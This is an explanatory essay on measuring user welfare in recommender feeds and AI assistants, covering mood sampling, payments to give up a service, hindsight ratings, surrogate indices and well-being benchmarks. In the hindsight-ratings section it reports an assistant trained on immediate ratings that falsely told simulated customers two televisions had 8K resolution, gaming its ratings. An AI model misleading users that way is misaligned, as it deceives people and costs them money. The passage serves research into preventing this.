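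Narrow questions detect smaller changes than broad ones, but only in what the researchers thought to ask about. A change to a feed could reduce bullying but keep people up later, and a survey about bullying would record only the improvement. An operator could ask the narrow questions in every test and the broad ones less often, in comparisons that cover many updates.

### Mood sampling and well-being scales

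In mood sampling, also called experience sampling, a phone prompts people at random moments to report how they feel and what they are doing. People don't have to remember or sum up the past two weeks, and researchers get many answers from each person. If someone's answers vary by about 20 points on a 100-point scale from one moment to the next, a single answer is a poor guide to their usual mood, but the average of 50 answers has a standard error of about 3 points.

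To measure a feed's effect on mood, researchers can randomly assign people to two versions, prompt them to report their mood throughout the day, and compare the averages. This would include effects that appear away from the screen, such as a bad mood the morning after a late night. The prompts are tiresome, though, and people may skip them when they are busiest or most upset.

Validated scales require less effort. Stray and colleagues asked feed users five questions about mood and rest that closely match the World Health Organization's WHO-5 index. On other scales, people judge their lives as a whole. These scales fit the preference account better because someone can be satisfied with a demanding life that isn't especially pleasant.

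A "validated" scale is usually one that researchers have checked for consistent results and for agreement with related measures, such as a diagnosis of depression. A scale that reliably distinguishes depressed people from others may still be too coarse to detect the effect of one feed update, particularly if illness, money and family account for most of the differences in people's scores.

### What a payment can measure

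Researchers can get more honest answers about how much people value a service by offering them real money to give it up. A participant names the lowest payment she would accept to go without the service for a month, and a computer draws an offer at random. If the offer is at least her price, she gives up the service and receives the amount offered. Suppose her true price is $40. Naming $60 can't increase her payment, but it would make her miss a $50 offer she wanted. If she names $20, she may have to give up the service for $30, which is less than it is worth to her.

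The payment a user would accept to leave a service combines everything she cares about in one figure, including benefits that no survey designer thought of. But money means more to some people than to others. A student who is short of rent may accept $40 to leave a service that matters as much to her as it does to a lawyer who demands $400. If a new autoplay feature makes it harder to stop watching, users may also demand more to leave, and the operator may wrongly conclude that they value the app more. Another problem appeared in the experiments on TikTok and Instagram, where users demanded payment to leave on their own even when they would have paid to close the platform for everyone.

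An operator that wants to evaluate its updates could instead ask users how much they would need to be paid to switch versions. Suppose people who have spent a year on the January version of the invented feed, V₀, want $6 to spend a month on the December version, V₂₀, while people who have used V₂₀ want $2 to spend a month on V₀. Each group prefers the version it is used to. If familiarity is worth the same amount, f, to both groups, and V₀ is worth d more than V₂₀, then f + d = 6 and f − d = 2. So familiarity is worth $4 a month and V₀ is better by $2 a month. The result would still be distorted if people had come to want what the updates provide, because f would then include more than familiarity.

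### Asking people to reflect

People can answer questions more carefully if they have time and information, which should help separate what they value from passing impulses. Records of behaviour can't separate the two. *Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Tan and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of someone who puts career ahead of relationships, whose choices look the same whether they come from ambition or social pressure.

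Economists and philosophers have tried to correct for this by counting only the preferences people would have with full information or without addiction. Edelman and colleagues object that someone still has to decide what counts as full information, and can't work that out from the preferences themselves.

How a question is asked can also change the answer. Kanwal and Tran cite experiments in which people favoured a medical treatment more when told its survival rate than when told its death rate, although the two figures were equivalent. People's preferences also depend on whether they choose, rate or price the options. An operator could therefore ask about V₀ and V₂₀ in several ways. If users prefer V₀ when they choose but V₂₀ when they name prices, the operator shouldn't treat either answer as their considered view.

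### Ratings once the consequences are known

When people rate an assistant's advice immediately, they have to guess how it will turn out. An assistant can earn a better rating by improving the advice or by making the user too optimistic about it. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) try to keep false optimism from raising ratings by showing evaluators a consequence of the advice before they rate it.

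Real consequences can take weeks to appear, and letting people suffer from bad advice would be unethical, so the researchers use simulations. In one, a shop assistant can see each product's features but the customer can't. The customer might need an 8K television, for example. A language model plays the customer and decides what to buy after talking to the assistant. The simulated customer rates the assistant only after learning whether the product met the requirement. Training on these ratings otherwise works as usual.

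As an assistant was trained on immediate ratings, the simulated customers' satisfaction rose while the value of their purchases fell. In one example, this assistant claimed that two televisions had 8K resolution when neither did. An assistant trained on hindsight ratings told the customer that none of the options had 8K resolution.

Liang and colleagues then tested models trained in these two ways on 200 people. Each person received a requirement, asked a chatbot about the products and decided whether to buy one. They rated the chatbot, and buyers then learned whether their product met the requirement. Everyone rated the chatbot again, and buyers could return the product. Utility was 0 for buying nothing and −1 for buying something unsuitable. For a suitable purchase, it was the lowest price of a suitable product divided by the price paid, so someone who paid $500 when the cheapest suitable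 product cost $400 scored 0.8.

| Assistant trained on | Immediate rating (out of 5) | Hindsight rating (out of 5) | Utility | Regret rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate ratings | 3.74 | 2.65 | −0.16 | 64% |
| Simulated hindsight | 3.69 | 3.71 | 0.43 | 23% |

An operator using only immediate ratings would slightly prefer the first assistant, but here the later rating was the better guide to whether people got what they needed.

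Shopping suits this method unusually well because the researchers chose the requirement and knew every product's features. Advice about ending a friendship can't be checked against a similar list of facts, so a simulator would have to predict how the friend would react and how the user would feel a year later. Liang and colleagues point out that even an inaccurate simulator gives the assistant no incentive to mislead the user, as long as the simulated outcome doesn't depend on what the assistant claimed. But the assistant can still learn to exploit the simulator's other mistakes. If the simulator overestimates how well confronting a friend turns out, the assistant will learn to recommend confrontation.

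Asking real users some weeks later avoids the simulator's errors but adds others. Those who fared worst may not reply. People also tend to value an option more after choosing it, and Kanwal and Tran report that this effect is most common when people were initially unsure. Someone who left a job on an assistant's advice may therefore call the advice good partly because they followed it.

### Predicting long-run outcomes from short-run ones

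Waiting a year for every result is impractical, so operators would like to predict it. Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2025), in *The Surrogate Index*, combine two sets of data. An experiment shows how a change affects several short-run measures. A second dataset, with no experiment in it, shows how those measures relate to the long-run outcome. In the simplest version, the predicted long-run effect is

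b₁d₁ + b₂d₂ + … + b_J d_J

where d_j is the effect on short-run measure j, and b_j is how strongly that measure predicts the outcome in the second dataset.

Suppose each extra point on a sleep score predicts well-being 0.01 standard deviations higher a year later, and each extra evening a week with friends predicts well-being 0.05 standard deviations higher. If an update lowers the sleep score by 3 points and adds 0.2 evenings a week, the index predicts a change in well-being of −0.03 + 0.01 = −0.02 standard deviations.

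The key assumption, called surrogacy, is that the short-run measures capture everything the update does to the outcome. Among people with the same short-run results and starting characteristics, knowing who received the update would not help predict well-being a year later. This fails if the update makes people anxious in a way that neither measure picks up. The people in the two datasets must also be comparable, so that the same sleep score predicts the same later well-being in both. Athey and colleagues prove that the datasets alone can't show whether these assumptions hold.

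They give an example of how a single measure can mislead. Clicks on an advert may predict purchases when the adverts are informative, but a clickbait advert attracts clicks from people with no interest in the product. Including the time people then spend on the seller's website reduces the error. (If a surrogate misleads badly enough, the result is the surrogate paradox.)

### How well the predictions have worked

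Athey and colleagues tested the method on a Californian job-training programme. They set aside the long-run results for one area, Riverside, and predicted them using the relation between early and later outcomes in three others. Six quarters of data were enough to come close to the actual nine-year effect on employment. However, *Estimating long-term treatment effects* checked surrogate estimates in nine long-run trials in development economics and found that they tended to be too low.

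Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool*, used 14 days of data from 200 Netflix tests to predict effects at day 63. The predictions led to the same statistical conclusion as the longer test about 95% of the time, but they identified only 65% of the versions that the longer test would have favoured for launch. Both figures can be true because most versions have no clear effect. If the longer test would favour 100 of 1,000 versions, a method that misses 35 of them and wrongly chooses 15 others will still agree with it 95% of the time.

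*Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop with 26 experts from 15 platforms and four universities. Most thought that short-run and long-run effects seldom have opposite signs, and that reversals seem more common than they are because interesting examples get published. The exceptions included changes to content quality signals and aggressive ways of making money in games. The simplest predictor of a long-run effect, the short-run effect on the same metric, was often hard to beat. This counts against assuming that every two-week gain in use will become a loss. But the long-run outcome was usually also a business metric, such as daily active users, and predicting it more accurately doesn't help if use and welfare differ.

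A permanent change also violates the surrogacy assumption. A feed that disturbs sleep still disturbs it in month ten, and measurements from the first two weeks don't include that later harm. *Estimating Effects of Long-Term Treatments* (2023) accounts for a lasting treatment by including it in the prediction alongside the short-term metrics, and reports better results than existing methods in two large experiments on WeChat.

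Operators can also make a surrogate less predictive by trying to raise it. A workshop participant gave the example of a platform that finds people active on day 7 tend to be active on day 60, and starts sending a notification every seven days. Sigerson and colleagues conclude that there is no substitute for a well-run long-term experiment. To predict well-being, an operator would need some year-long experiments that measure well-being at the end.

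### Well-being tests for assistants

Developers have begun to test how assistants treat people in distress. In October 2025, OpenAI published results for an updated GPT-5 on more than 1,000 difficult conversations about suicide and self-harm. By the company's automated grading, 91% of the answers met standards it had developed with clinicians, up from 77% for the previous version. Clinicians who graded answers themselves agreed with one another only 71–77% of the time.

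Independent benchmarks from 2025 cover more of ordinary life. The Flourishing AI Benchmark scores answers on seven dimensions, including close relationships, health and faith. This approach comes closest to an objective-list account of welfare. HumaneBench uses about 800 scenarios and repeats them with instructions to put the user's well-being first or to disregard it. Many models behaved harmfully when told to disregard it, which shows how much an operator's instructions can affect users.

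All three evaluations grade what an assistant writes, and none followed users to find out whether those with a higher-scoring assistant later fared better. A good answer to someone in danger is worth having even without such a study, but for everyday advice, the link between a high score and a better life is an assumption.

Liang and colleagues' results suggest that the size of a benchmark difference may be a poor guide to the size of the difference in user welfare. On a standard test of sycophancy, where lower is better, a model trained on immediate ratings scored 0.700 and one trained on simulated hindsight scored 0.667. Regret rates among shoppers were much further apart, at 64% for the first model and 23% for the second. The benchmark ranked the models correctly but gave little indication of how much they differed in regret.

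Researchers could begin to validate the benchmarks without new trials by running them on assistants from completed ones. In the trial by Kirk and colleagues, for example, emotional health after four weeks did not differ between the warmer and colder versions. A benchmark that gave those versions very different scores would not be predicting emotional health over that period, although it might be detecting attachment. To learn how much each of seven dimensions matters, researchers would need at least seven suitable long-run comparisons, and preferably many more. Sigerson and colleagues report that few platforms have enough such experiments even for their own metrics.

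### When users lower their standards

Surveys can miss a slow decline if people judge a feed against what they have come to expect. Suppose a user rates her feed 7 out of 10 in January. It gets worse over the year, as do the feeds on other apps, and by December she gives 7 to a feed she would have given 5 in January. If other users adjust in the same way, the operator's chart of average satisfaction stays flat. Her December answer may accurately report how satisfied she feels, but it is no longer on the same scale as her January answer.

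A holdout group does not automatically correct for changing standards. People on V₂₀ may lower their standards while people still on V₀ keep theirs. If everyone rates their own feed 7, comparing the two groups shows no difference, even if V₂₀ is worse. The operator can avoid this problem by having both groups rate both versions, or by measuring something that doesn't depend on standards, such as hours of sleep.

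Retrospective re-rating is another partial remedy. In December, the operator asks the same user to rate the January feed by her current standard. If she gives January 9 and December 7, the feed has fallen by 2 points on a single scale, although she originally gave it 7 in both months. But she may remember January too fondly, or believe that apps always get worse.

The holdout group can help estimate that error. Suppose its members rated their feed 7 in both months, but in December they say the January feed deserved 7.5. Their version has not changed, so the extra half point presumably comes from memory or nostalgia. If other users are equally nostalgic, the real decline is about 1.5 points. This correction still depends on memory, and it doesn't help if the updates have changed what people want from a feed. Someone who has lost interest in long articles may re-rate the January feed lower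 because it was full of them.

Few researchers have followed users long enough to study such effects. *What News Recommendation Research Did (But Mostly Didn't) Teach Us* (2025), by a team that runs a news recommender, found little or no published work on how users' experience of recommenders changes over time, or on how long a change takes to have its full effect. The team builds regular surveys into its platform and keeps them short by asking one question for each thing it wants to measure.

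### The objection from paternalism

A company that measures welfare may use the result to overrule its users. Suppose the company finds that people who watch a certain kind of video at night feel worse the next day. It could stop recommending these videos to someone who enjoys them, knows they may make her feel worse and accepts that. On the preference account, she may be right about her welfare and the company wrong. The company could also use its record of her moods to sell her things when she feels low.

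A company can also use survey results to justify a decision it has already made. Cunningham and colleagues note that a platform can try different wordings until it finds an innocuous question whose answers can be used to support a more controversial intervention. Users would then appear to have asked for a change that the company wanted.

One reply is that ranking by engagement is not neutral either, because it favours whatever impulses are easiest to trigger, and users never chose that standard. The objection therefore applies to every ranking, though a company that claims to know what is good for people may feel entitled to go further than one that only counts clicks. Another reply is that an operator can measure welfare without acting on the result. It could publish the finding about late-night videos and leave viewers to decide.

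Letting users choose the measure answers the objection more directly. One person might want a feed judged by whether she sleeps well, and another by whether he keeps in touch with friends. Moehring and colleagues propose requiring platforms to offer an easily accessible choice of recommender systems, including at least one designed for users' long-term value, and to publish the metrics they use for that value. Users who distrust the company's idea of a good feed could then check its metrics and choose another system.

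Platforms at the workshop reported that only a few percent of people use most ranking controls, although one platform had raised participation as much as tenfold by making controls more prominent. Most people may never choose how their content is ranked, so someone has to set a default for them. For minors, Moehring and colleagues would make the default a recommender designed for their long-term value, or a non-personalised one if the platform doesn't know enough about that value. This is openly paternalistic, but many people who reject paternalism towards adults accept it for children.

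Edelman and colleagues hope to avoid imposing one view of a good life by describing what a value is, without specifying which values people should hold. Their approach would count friendship as a value but not addiction. Many people would accept that distinction, but someone still has to classify the cases in between, such as a game that a lonely man plays for six hours a day and calls the best part of his life.

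A feed can also influence which measure its users choose. If a user replaced the measure she picked when she joined, the operator could keep reporting the original beside the new one, so she could see whether the feed had improved by her original measure.
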